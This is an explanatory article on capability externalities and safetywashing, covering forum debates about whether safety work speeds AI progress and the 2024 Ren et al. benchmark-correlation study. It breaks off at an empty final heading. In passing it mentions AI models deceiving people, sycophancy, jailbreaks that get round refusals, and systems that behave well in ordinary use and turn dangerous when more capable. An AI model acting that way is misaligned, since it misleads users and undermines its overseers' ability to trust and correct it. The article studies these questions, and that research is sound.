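# Do beneficial and safety-branded AI projects advance general AI capability?

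## What a capability externality is

A capability externality is an increase in the general ability of AI systems as a side effect of work done for another purpose. Safety research is the usual example. A team trains an AI model (a computer program that learns its behaviour from data) to be more truthful or harder to misuse, and the training method also makes the model better at mathematics, programming and answering questions. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) introduced the term in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide for researchers who want to judge whether their work reduces the risk of catastrophe from AI.

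Projects that do not aim at the safety of AI itself can have the same side effect, for example a model that helps biologists or one that finds security flaws in software. Companies and funders may call such projects safe, defensive or beneficial, but these labels describe the purpose of the work, and whether it also makes AI systems more capable in general is a separate question of fact.

### General capability and benchmarks

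The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them under specific conditions. A chess program has a strong but narrow capability. General capability is how well a system does across many ordinary tasks, such as reasoning, recalling knowledge and writing code.

The definition includes the word "ordinary" because Hendrycks and Mazeika restrict general capability to typical tasks, environments and problems. They do this because of the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no learning method beats the others on average across all possible problems. A system can therefore be generally capable only relative to the tasks that people actually set.

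Researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems on a fixed set of tasks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, describe a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric, such as a thousand exam questions and the percentage answered correctly. A benchmark's name reflects what its designers meant to measure, but its scores may reflect something else. When Desai and colleagues ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks, the ranking on BBQ-accuracy, a test meant to measure social bias, resembled the rankings on reasoning tests more closely than those on other bias tests.

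Frontier capability is the general capability of the most capable systems at a given time. Some definitions are broader. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if it trails the best results on a broad set of general benchmarks by no more than a year. Under either definition, a method that improves a small model from poor to mediocre produces a capability externality without advancing the frontier. To establish that it also advances the frontier, someone has to show that it still works on the strongest systems, or that their developers have gained from it in some other way.

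### From economics to the three-model picture

In economics, an externality is an effect that a decision has on people who took no part in it and that prices don't reflect. Pollution is the traditional harmful example. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) describes research and development as a beneficial one. A company pays for research, the findings add to general knowledge, and other people build on them without the company earning anything from their success.

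A capability externality only loosely resembles the research case. The term does not imply that the effect is good or bad, and Hendrycks and Mazeika state that they do not regard capability as good or bad in itself. The gain also does not have to reach outsiders. If a company's safety training makes its own model more capable, the company can sell the improved model and keep the proceeds, which an economist would hesitate to call an externality. In AI, the term covers any gain in general capability that comes as a by-product, whoever benefits. "Spillover" is the broader term for any route by which a result, method, dataset or income from one project advances another, and a capability externality is a spillover into general capability.

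Hendrycks and Mazeika explain the idea with a chart that compares three models on a safety metric and on general capability. A researcher who wants to raise Model A's safety score could end up with Model B or Model C. Both score higher than A on the safety metric, but B has the same general capability as A, while C has more. The rise in general capability from A to C is the capability externality.

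Model B is the clearer case of progress in safety. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose models in this family usually gain one point on the safety metric for every two points of general capability, even without safety work.

| Model | General capability | Safety score | Safety score that capability alone would bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 50 |

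B and C have the same safety score. In B the whole ten-point gain comes from the safety method, while in C an ordinary gain in capability would have produced the same ten points. Real cases can fall between the two. A model with a capability of 60 and a safety score of 50 would be five points safer than its capability predicts, but it would still have a capability externality of ten points. An externality therefore does not mean that the safety work has failed.

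Hendrycks and Mazeika give an example from image recognition. They compared models' accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with their performance at anomaly detection, which means identifying inputs unlike the training data. More accurate models were generally better at detecting anomalies, but some methods improved detection without simply raising accuracy. A result like model B is therefore possible in practice, at least for that task.

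### Differential progress

The preference for model B reflects an older idea, "differential technological development", which Bostrom (2002) proposed in *Existential Risks*, a paper on threats to the survival of humanity. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. He argued that a ban on a commercially attractive technology would probably not hold, but that people can still influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. In biotechnology, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come early and biological weapons to come as late as possible. The same passage recommends promoting superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because it could help against other threats, so he did not treat AI as simply dangerous.

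Bostrom's examples compare one technology with another. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the idea within a single technology, and ask whether research makes an AI system safer than the default course of development would have. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this differential safety progress in *Safetywashing*. More generally, differential progress improves safety or defence by more than general capability would have improved it anyway. This always involves a comparison with a default, which is often hard to establish. The default in the table above was an assumption, but a researcher has to estimate it from data.

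### Two claims that need different evidence

People who say that safety and capability "go together" may mean that more capable models score higher on safety tests, or that safety work makes models more capable. Either claim can be true without the other.

Hendrycks and Mazeika list several ways in which capability can serve safety goals. Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from a large amount of data, raises accuracy and also helps the model handle unusual inputs. An agent that understands its surroundings better is more capable and may cause fewer accidents. One that plans further ahead can reach harder goals and may also become more careful about irreversible steps. The textbook section *Safety and General Capabilities* adds that a more capable language model is better at avoiding harmful answers, but its stronger reasoning may also make it better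 at deceiving people.

Pursuing a safety goal can also raise general capability, and Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss two examples. The first is training models on human preferences. Users prefer smart assistants, so a model that learns to satisfy them over a wide range of tasks, including summaries and code, tends to become smarter. The second is truthfulness, which can involve accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty. Improving accuracy raises general capability almost by definition, while work on honesty is more likely to leave it unchanged.

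Ren and colleagues collected the scores of dozens of models and checked whether the more capable ones also did better on safety tests. Such a correlation can show that capable models tend to score higher on safety, but not that any safety method made a model more capable. If developers spend more computing power on each new model, and this alone raises both scores, the correlation will be high even if the safety teams contributed nothing to capability. Spillover can also occur when the correlation is zero, because a method that researchers invent to improve a safety score unrelated to capability may later help somebody build a stronger system.

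The most direct way to test whether safety work makes models more capable is to apply a safety method to one model and measure both safety and general capability before and after. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers report both measurements. This isolates the method's effect on that model, but it cannot detect what happens when another laboratory adopts the method two years later. Histories of particular methods can trace such adoption, but they need an estimate of the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the project. If another group was about to publish the same method anyway, the project perhaps advanced capability by only a few months, even if every leading company went on to use the method.

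### Two senses of safetywashing

The word "safetywashing" is modeled on "greenwashing", the practice of making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. "Safetywashing" has two common senses.

A company may present work as safety work to help its reputation, even if the work does little for safety. Ren and colleagues suggest that companies do this most when they face public pressure or regulatory attention. They add that readers tend to treat whatever a safety team releases as safety research, and that grant applicants have a reason to describe capability work in the language of safety. These accounts of incentives are plausible, but Ren and colleagues do not count cases.

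The other sense concerns measurement: a safety benchmark may in fact measure capability. A developer can then train a larger model, watch the score rise and announce an advance in safety. Ren and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Brier score, which researchers often use to compare methods of calibration. The score is the average squared gap between the probabilities that a model gives and what turns out to be true, so a lower score is better. It splits into two parts:

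Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

In this formula, c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often its answers at that level of confidence are correct. The (p − c)² part is the calibration error. The p(1 − p) part, which statisticians call refinement, shrinks towards zero as the model becomes highly accurate.

A model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is a model that always states 90% and is right 90% of the time. Yet their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. Anyone who reads the score as a measure of calibration will wrongly conclude that the more accurate model is far better calibrated. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing calibration techniques on the same model. Ren and colleagues object to its use across models, where it mostly reflects accuracy.

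The two senses of safetywashing can occur separately. A company can advertise safety work that changes neither safety nor capability, and a careful academic with nothing to sell can pick a benchmark that tracks capability. When the two occur together, someone presents a capability gain as a safety gain, which is the most useful meaning of the word for questions about spillovers. This does not require an intention to mislead, though some researchers hear the word as an accusation of bad faith. Usage is also still shifting. *Safety Washing*, a paper on large language models, applies the phrase to evaluations that systematically overestimate how safe a model is, a definition that does not mention capability.

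Safetywashing also differs from a capability externality because it lies in how people describe the work, not in what the work caused. A laboratory that publishes a safety method and openly reports that the method also raised mathematics test scores has produced an externality but has not safetywashed.

### The kinds of work at issue

Alignment training aims to make a model use its capabilities in line with human intentions. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the model for the kind of answer they rate highly. Raters may reward competence along with good behaviour, so this training could also increase general capability. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that some alignment techniques may make it easier for malicious people to misuse AI systems. This side effect is distinct from a capability externality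 because it could happen with no change in general capability, for instance if a model became more obedient to whoever was using it.

Interpretability researchers try to understand how a model works internally, including why it produced a particular output. If they can explain why a model fails at some task, its developers might be able to build one that succeeds.

Evaluations systematically assess what a model can do, where it is vulnerable and what effects it may have. They might also advance general capability by giving developers a target. Ren and colleagues describe a benchmark as an implicit competition among developers. A demanding new test of autonomous work on a computer, for example, can serve as both a warning for regulators and a training goal for companies.

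In AI for science, researchers build or adapt models for problems in fields such as biology and mathematics. The datasets, training methods or income from this work might later help someone develop a general-purpose model. Low general capability doesn't prove that a scientific model is safe, because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* notes, a system trained on specialized data can be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly on general benchmarks.

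Cyber defence uses AI to find and repair weaknesses in software before attackers exploit them. A model that learns to do this has to read large programs and carry out long chains of steps, and the training might make it better at programming in general. To apply the three-model picture to cyber defence and science, we replace the safety metric with another measure, such as the number of flaws repaired or the accuracy of predictions about proteins, and keep the same measure of general capability.

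## Arguments about whether such spillovers matter

People who accept that safety work can also advance general AI capability disagree about whether researchers should avoid work that does. Some want safety researchers to choose work that adds as little as possible to general capability. Others think this rule would reduce safety overall. A few argue that technical safety research does more harm than good unless governments regulate AI. Most of the dispute has taken place on internet forums and consists largely of arguments and rough estimates rather than measurements.

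### The case for avoiding spillovers

The case that spillovers matter begins with the mixed effects of capability on safety. A smarter model may make fewer mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone uses it maliciously or if people lose control of it. Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow the philosophical distinction between intellectual and moral virtues. An agent can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or just. A researcher who raises a safety score by making the model smarter therefore can't be sure that the total risk has fallen.

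They also argue that capability research is not neglected. When many people already work on a problem, one more researcher usually adds little, so someone who wants to reduce risk should look for problems that few others study. This point can weaken their case, because if an extra capability researcher adds little, a safety researcher who advances capability by accident probably adds little too.

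Finally, spillovers may bring dangerous systems sooner. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives the basic reason to worry: safety progress takes time, and at each stage developers need enough progress to ensure that the next generation of systems will not destroy humanity. AI systems may come to do most of the safety research, but they will also need time.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's moderate conclusion is that safety research should aim for differential progress. Their stricter one, which they call more precautionary, is that it should avoid raising general capability at all. They do not want safety researchers to treat capability researchers as opponents, and compare the two groups to security engineers and the software engineers they work with.

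### Three objections and the replies to them

Some researchers say they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. For example, nobody can examine how an AI system carries out a long deception until a system can plan that far ahead. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of important and neglected problems can be studied already. They add that the rest of the field will raise capability anyway, and safety researchers can use the stronger models when they arrive. This is a good reason not to build stronger models for the sake of safety research, though it depends on outside researchers getting access to companies' models.

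Another objection is that a developer with good intentions should race ahead, so that the first very powerful system is in safe hands. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any team can reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. Even if one could, they say, spending the same resources on safety research might reduce the risk more. Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, criticises a related suggestion by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that moving faster could keep less cautious projects out of the field. He points out that staff at three competing companies can all use this argument at once, and asks whether OpenAI's quick release of ChatGPT stopped Google from starting new AI projects.

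The remaining objection is that safety work gives false reassurance, which leads companies to release models earlier. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered in 2022 that many companies had no credible safety effort, and some had no safety research team. They accepted that false reassurance could become a problem later. Their answer is weaker now because the best-known developers employ safety researchers and can point to them when customers or politicians ask about risk.

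### The case against a strict rule

In January 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that people talk about capability and alignment as if they were independent, but that "they're almost the same thing". According to *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, he added that progress on capability had helped OpenAI make its systems safer, and that progress on safety had helped make them more capable.

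Readers of the transcript debated this remark in the comments. One of them, who had done early research on training AI with human feedback, rejected both Altman's claim and the strict rule against spillovers. This critic worried most about AI systems that try to cause harm. The critic argued that this danger depends on how safe a system is when it reaches a given level of capability, and that reaching that level sooner does not help. The critic agreed that more intelligence reduces accidents, such as car crashes or misread military situations, but considered these a smaller part of the danger.

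One critic of a strict rule against such spillovers argued that it would rule out some of the most realistic safety work. Companies hesitate to use AI in many products because it is unreliable and confidently states falsehoods. Research that fixes either problem makes those products more valuable, so a researcher following the rule could not work on either. The critic thought losing this research would do far more harm than the resulting small delay in AI adoption would do good.

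The critic also estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored spillovers completely, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%, or less than four days over a year. Even adding 10% more people to capability research might speed progress by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress also depends on computing power. The critic offered these figures as a rough argument from first principles and said the facts of a particular case could overturn them.

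Another commenter defended the strict rule and said it would require little sacrifice. Work on anomaly detection, model transparency and resistance to deliberate attacks usually improves safety without making models more accurate. In image recognition, training models to resist attacks even tends to lower their accuracy on ordinary images. The commenter also argued that not everything that makes a product more valuable is a gain in capability, since a model can become easier to sell without becoming more intelligent.

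The two were partly talking about different things. A product can become more reliable without any change in general capability and still produce a spillover by earning money that pays for the next, more capable model.

The defender and the critic also disagreed about how researchers should make decisions. The defender agreed that the balance between safety and capability is what ultimately matters, but did not trust researchers to judge it case by case, because they are uncertain about the effects, compete with one another, and have strong incentives to believe their own work is justified despite its effect on capability. A plain instruction to avoid measurable capability gains, the defender argued, is harder to reinterpret, especially in a large field. The critic preferred to weigh each case, since ten units of safety with one unit of capability are better than one unit of safety with none.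 Both have a point, because a strict rule protects against self-deception but also rejects projects with a very good balance. Proposals to score research by its effect on capability are meant to allow case-by-case weighing while making it harder for researchers to excuse their own work.

They disagreed less about building larger models sooner just to study their safety. The critic also opposed this, because it advances capability on purpose and so has a larger effect, and because most of the safety research can wait until such models exist anyway.

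### Would someone else have done it anyway?

A common defence of safety work with spillovers is that other people would soon have produced the same advance. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a disputed case. He argued that other methods worked nearly as well at the time, and that the more important the technique became, the more certain it was that somebody would develop it. He also expected incidental progress from safety research to be a small part of total progress, because safety researchers are few and are not trying to speed it up.

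The AI safety company Conjecture argued against this defence in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It said that few researchers work at the cutting edge and that they were under little market pressure before ChatGPT, so an idea that looks obvious to one of them may go unused for years. Conjecture also argued that small advances compound, so if progress is exponential, a slight push now could bring a catastrophe much closer. It warned that if every safety researcher dismissed their own contribution as negligible, the contributions would soon add up.

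An alignment researcher who had worked at DeepMind answered the claim about compounding in the comments. The "small" push in Conjecture's graph was equal to a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe, which is enormous for one project. The commenter also pointed out that exponential growth does not enlarge the effect of a single push. To see why, suppose that capability C grows in proportion to its current level:

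dC/dt = kC

Suppose capability doubles every twelve months and a new method immediately raises it by 5%. The rest of the field would have needed about 0.8 months to make the same gain, so every later milestone arrives about 0.8 months early, whether it was one year away or ten.

The result changes if the method raises the growth rate itself. If k becomes 5% higher and stays there, a milestone 60 months away arrives after about 57. One of the essay's authors suggested this could happen if a discovery drew in another two billion dollars of investment, which then grew by 20% a year. So it matters a great deal whether a spillover advances the field once or attracts money and people that keep speeding it up. The essay had little evidence about which happens, and its graph could not settle the question.

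Christiano also argued against holding back because avoiding a useful technique can create an "overhang", a gap between what existing AI could do and what people have so far got it to do. People then underestimate AI for longer, and progress is more abrupt when someone closes the gap. Conjecture replied that closing an overhang just means discovering capabilities sooner. It cited prompting a model to reason step by step, which a small circle of users knew about for a few years before companies began training models to do it.

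Another commenter suggested that closing the gap early would clearly be good only if somebody was almost certain to close it eventually and closing it early would not change later progress, for example by attracting extra investment. These conditions are hard to meet, and Conjecture is right that people should not take them for granted. This makes the benefit hard to establish, but it does not show that closing the gap is usually harmful.

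### Safer systems are deployed sooner

Safety research can also speed up the use of AI without changing what a model can do. A company may hold back a system that fails too often, because customers will not buy it or because its managers fear the consequences. Once researchers have reduced the failures, the company releases the system.

Safety research can increase the total risk by making a system safe enough for a company to release, if the company accepts more danger than society would. It might, since it bears only part of the harm. Suppose a company will release a system once the chance of a disaster falls below 5%, and safety research cuts the chance from 10% to 4%. Without the research, the company would have held the system back, so the research has raised the risk from zero to 4%. But if the company would have released the system at 10% anyway, the same research has lowered the risk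 by six percentage points. The argument therefore depends on whether the danger was holding the company back, and on whether a less cautious competitor would have released a similar system.

Whether such spillovers matter also depends on how AI systems fail. If they fail gradually, with small accidents before large ones, most safety research reduces some harm. The worrying case is a system that behaves well in ordinary use and becomes dangerous only when it is much more capable. Fixing the visible faults of such a system could make its developer too confident about the hidden ones.

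*Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that technical advances in safety sometimes make humanity less safe. Its author nevertheless welcomed the quick release of OpenAI's GPT-4, because it helped the public come to terms with what AI could do. Altman, in the interview, also favoured releasing weak and imperfect systems early, so that institutions could adapt while the stakes were low.

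The commenter who defended the strict rule did not think it should cover deployment. Safe products may well bring advanced AI closer, but much less than direct work on capability does. Almost anything could count as harmful by this standard, including public warnings about AI, since they attract attention and investment.

### The claim that safety research does net harm

Remmelt thinks that technical safety research at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind cannot keep up with the growing complexity of their models. In the meantime, he argues, techniques for inspecting and aligning models help the companies turn them into products, and research into dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. He adds that competition can push safety staff into commercial work, and that a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, influence politicians and attract customers.

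Derek Shiller replied under Remmelt's post that safety researchers inside a company can see what it is doing, and that colleagues who eat lunch with them every day may take their concerns more seriously. He added that these researchers can report reckless behaviour, which outsiders often cannot detect. Remmelt called this last point the crux. He would have some hope that their presence was a net benefit if they did expose bad practices, but he doubted they would. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours also disagreed with Remmelt, saying that even a role outside safety at one of these companies could be the best career step for some people.

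Only part of Remmelt's case concerns spillovers. A safety team could help its employer's reputation without making any model more capable, and safety research might advance capabilities just as much if it were done at a university. His case is therefore mostly a reason to ask who employs safety researchers and who controls their results.

The more recent *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (the probability that AI destroys humanity) assumes the opposite, that safety measures slow a company down. It appeared after the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. It argues that without regulation, cautious companies adopt the measures researchers recommend, while reckless ones ignore them and pull ahead. Their lead then grows, because better models attract more investment and help build their successors. The author concludes that the movement should put more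 money and people into policy, preferably without cutting research budgets.

The author calls the assumption that caution slows a company down perhaps the weakest in the argument, and concedes that the leading companies have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. Spillovers weaken the assumption further, because if a safety method also makes models more capable or easier to sell, a cautious company loses less by adopting it and a reckless one has a selfish reason to do the same. The argument works best for safety measures that are costly and bring no commercial benefit, which have the smallest spillovers. A researcher who follows the strict rule may therefore produce methods that reckless companies ignore.

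### A worked example

A simple formula shows how some of these arguments fit together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a method that any of these writers use:

Net gain = a·x − q·y

Here x is the number of months of safety progress a project produces, and y is the number of months by which it brings dangerous capability closer. The variable a is the share of x that nobody else would have produced, and q is the corresponding share of y.

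| x | y | a | q | Net gain in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −1 |

In the first two rows, nobody else would have done any of the work, so the result depends only on whether the project adds more to safety than to capability. The next two rows illustrate Christiano's defence. Others would have produced much of the capability gain anyway, so the project that lost a month now comes out ahead. It breaks even when q is two thirds.

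Someone making that defence can overlook that other people might have made the safety progress too. In the last row, they would have made three quarters of it, and the project is back to a loss of one month. Anyone who says that others were about to publish the same method has to reduce both a and q, unless there is reason to think the safety benefit was harder to replace.

The formula treats a month of safety progress as worth exactly a month of delay, though nobody has a standard way to measure safety progress. It leaves out the benefits of capability, such as fewer accidents, and does not account for which company gains. A single figure for y also does not distinguish a one-time advance from a lasting increase in the growth rate.

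People also cannot simply add up their separate values of q. Suppose three laboratories are about to publish the same method. Each can truthfully say that the other two would have published it anyway, so each has a q close to zero. But if all three held back, the method might not appear for years.

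## The 2024 study of safety benchmarks and general capability

Both sides of the dispute about spillovers make claims about how closely safety and capability are related. In 2024 Ren and colleagues tested one of these claims on dozens of models and published the result at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The team included Hendrycks and Mazeika, who drew the three-model chart, and most of its members worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation.

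The team asked whether a developer could raise its scores on common safety benchmarks just by building a more capable model. They concluded that this was likely for around half of the benchmarks. Their figures come from models released in 2023 and the first half of 2024, and leading systems are now far more capable.

### The capabilities score

The study covered 27 base models and 26 chat models. A base model has only been pretrained, and a chat model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Ren and colleagues analysed the two groups separately and mostly reported results for chat models. The models ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

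To measure general capability, the team ran every model on twelve benchmarks of common sense, logic, science, medicine, mathematics and general knowledge. One of them was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects. Raw scores on different benchmarks are hard to combine, because a gap of five points may be large on one test and trivial on another. The team therefore normalised each score:

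z = (model's score − average score) / standard deviation

If models average 60% on a benchmark with a standard deviation of 10 points, a model that gets 75% has a z of 1.5. After this step each model has twelve comparable numbers, and the capabilities score is a weighted sum of them:

Capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

The weights come from principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising many measurements with a few. The first principal component is the set of weights that spreads the models' weighted scores out as much as possible, provided the squared weights add up to one. It captured 70.8% of the variation in the benchmark results for chat models and 78.3% for base models. With twelve unrelated benchmarks and a large number of models, it would capture about a twelfth, or 8%.

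A little arithmetic explains where a figure like 70.8% comes from. If every pair of the twelve benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component would capture this share of the variation:

(1 + 11r) / 12

The average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks was 67.5% for chat models. Putting that into the formula gives 70.2%, almost exactly what the team found. The large first component therefore means that models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others, but it does not establish that the models have a single faculty of intelligence.

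*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), by adamk, Ren and colleagues, is a forum post that summarises the study. A reader of the post asked why they had not simply averaged the benchmarks. Adam Khoja, who posts as adamk, replied that an average weights every benchmark equally, while their method gives more weight to benchmarks that separate the models better. He suspected a plain average would lead to much the same conclusions.

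The scores are relative, and zero is the group's average. Among chat models, Mixtral 8x22B scored highest, at 4.85, and the smallest Qwen-1.5 model scored lowest, at −7.56. The scores reflect more than model size. Llama-3 8B, with eight billion parameters, scored 1.10, almost as high as Llama-2 70B, a previous-generation model with 70 billion parameters, which scored 1.21.

### The two correlations

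The team then collected the same models' results on safety benchmarks, reversing the scale where necessary so that a higher number always meant a safer model. On a test of resistance to attack, for example, they used the share of attacks that failed.

For each safety benchmark they calculated the capabilities correlation, which is the Spearman rank correlation between the safety scores and the capabilities scores. This measure depends only on the order of the models. When there are no ties, the formula is

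ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Ren and colleagues would write this as 80%. A value of 100% means that the two orders are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. Even 80% leaves room for surprises, since capability rank then accounts for only 64% (0.8 squared) of the variation in safety rank.

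They also correlated each safety benchmark with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. When developers had not published this number, they estimated it as six times the model's parameter count times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. For example, a model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens would come to 6 × 10²² operations. They found or estimated compute for 21 of the 26 chat models.

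The compute correlation does not depend on which capability benchmarks the team picked, but it isn't much of an independent test. Among base models, compute and the capabilities score had a correlation of 96.5%, so the two put the models in almost the same order.

### Results for chat models

Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test similar skills. The average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 67.5%. The table gives the main results for chat models, from the most positive to the most negative.

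| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation | Compute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Right answers about long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Choosing the truth over a common misconception | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that an AI judge rates highly | 78.7% | 79.8% |
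| GPQA | Right answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that users prefer to a rival model's | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Fewer social stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing on the basis of a stereotype | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI, utility score | Safer behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% | −66.8% |
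| WMDP, chemistry | Less knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Less knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% | −85.7% |
| WMDP, biology | Less knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

The 67.5% baseline makes the safety benchmarks look slightly closer to capability than they are. It comes from correlating single benchmarks with one another, while the table correlates a single benchmark with a score that pools twelve. Pooling evens out the quirks of individual tests, which tends to raise the correlation. The twelve capability benchmarks correlate with the capabilities score at between 61.5% and 89.7%, with an average of about 83%. That average is too high a baseline, because each of the twelve contributes to the score. On either comparison, QuALITY, ETHICS and TruthfulQA look like ordinary capability benchmarks, while Chatbot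 Arena is less clear.

Two of the entries at the top of the table, QuALITY and GPQA, are unusual safety benchmarks. Researchers have used them in experiments on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that the human supervisors do not fully understand. These experiments test whether a supervisor can get reliable answers from a model that knows more. A model's own score on the questions does not measure that, so it is hardly surprising that the score correlates with capability. Ren and colleagues accept that oversight techniques might help with distinct safety problems, but object that researchers evaluate them on benchmarks like these and then report better question answering as progress in safety. Others now use GPQA openly as a capability test.

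Based on the ethics results, Ren and colleagues tentatively distinguish between what a model knows and how it tends to behave. More capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise moral considerations, but worse on MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, which measure behaviour. They warn against using this distinction to predict the result for a new benchmark without measuring it. Even within ETHICS, the correlation with general capability ranged from 38.8% for questions about duties to 75.0% for questions about which outcome is more pleasant.

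Small differences in a benchmark's design can greatly change its correlation with general capability. BBQ asks about short scenes in which a reader might fall back on a stereotype. In half of the questions, the scene is ambiguous and does not contain the answer, and the model should say so. The other half adds the missing information, so it tests reading comprehension. Scores on the ambiguous half have a −37.3% correlation with general capability, compared with +76.8% for the other half. BBQ's creators presented the second half as a comparison for the first, but Google DeepMind listed it among the safety results for its Gemma models. Ren and colleagues cite this as an example of developers ignoring the instructions that come with a benchmark.

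TruthfulQA's correlation with general capability also depends on how answers are scored. It was 81.2% for the multiple-choice version. The team also had chat models write their own answers and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge them. When GPT-4o marked only whether an answer was true, the correlation was 32.8%. A weak model can do as well as a strong one on this measure by replying "I have no comment", which isn't false. When answers also had to be informative, the correlation was 72.9%.

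Tests of adversarial robustness, which measure how well a model handles inputs designed to make it fail, also split into groups. Older language tests, which use deliberately tricky or altered text, had correlations with capability of between 45.8% and 81.5%. For jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusal to help with something harmful, the correlations were between −28.4% and −42.8%. Tests of image models split in the same way. The older tests may have measured something distinct from capability when they were new, since researchers built several of them around the weaknesses of particular early models.

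Ren and colleagues use these splits to criticise how some safety researchers choose their problems. For most areas, they give verbal arguments for and against working on them, then argue that such reasoning is a poor guide to the correlations. They are right that some of the results would have been hard to guess. But Hendrycks, a co-author, wrote the arguments, and many of them concern whether a problem is important rather than whether its benchmark tracks capability. Asking researchers to predict the correlations before anyone had calculated them would have been a fairer test.

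### The calibration example

Calibration is the study's most precise example of how a safety metric can become a capability metric. The Brier score combines calibration error with a refinement term that rewards accuracy.

A few lines of algebra show where the two terms come from. Take all the answers that a model gives with confidence c, and call the fraction that are correct p. A correct answer has a squared error of (1 − c)² and a wrong one has a squared error of c². The average is

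p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = c² − 2pc + p = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is the squared calibration error. The second term does not contain c, so better calibration alone cannot reduce it. It falls only if the model becomes more accurate or gets better at distinguishing answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong.

The table adds an overconfident model to the two well-calibrated ones from the earlier example.

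| Model | Stated confidence | Share correct | Squared calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and well calibrated | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Strong and well calibrated | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Strong and overconfident | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The overconfident model assigns 100% confidence to its answers and is wrong a tenth of the time, yet its Brier score is far better than that of the weak model, which has no calibration error. Someone who used Brier scores to choose the better-calibrated model would therefore pick the overconfident one.

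In real models too, the Brier score mostly reflected accuracy. Across chat models answering MMLU, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5% (after the team reversed the score so that higher was better). The correlation was only 20.1% for the root mean square calibration error, which leaves out the refinement term. For image models, the corresponding correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%. In these comparisons, the team used accuracy on the same dataset rather than the capabilities score.

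The low correlation for calibration error is less certain than the high one for the Brier score. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, calibration error had a 47.9% correlation with chat models' accuracy, which is above the team's threshold for a low correlation. The correlation fell to −7.0% after the team adjusted the models' confidence using temperature tuning, a standard correction. Calibration error was also higher in chat models than in base models, by 11.5% on average, so the extra training that chat models receive may have made their confidence less reliable.

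Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would stick to using the Brier score only to compare techniques on the same model. Early work on image models' resistance to blurred and distorted pictures used metrics that controlled for capability, but later researchers increasingly used metrics that did not. The team therefore prefers metrics that exclude capability by design, such as calibration error.

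### From correlation to spillover

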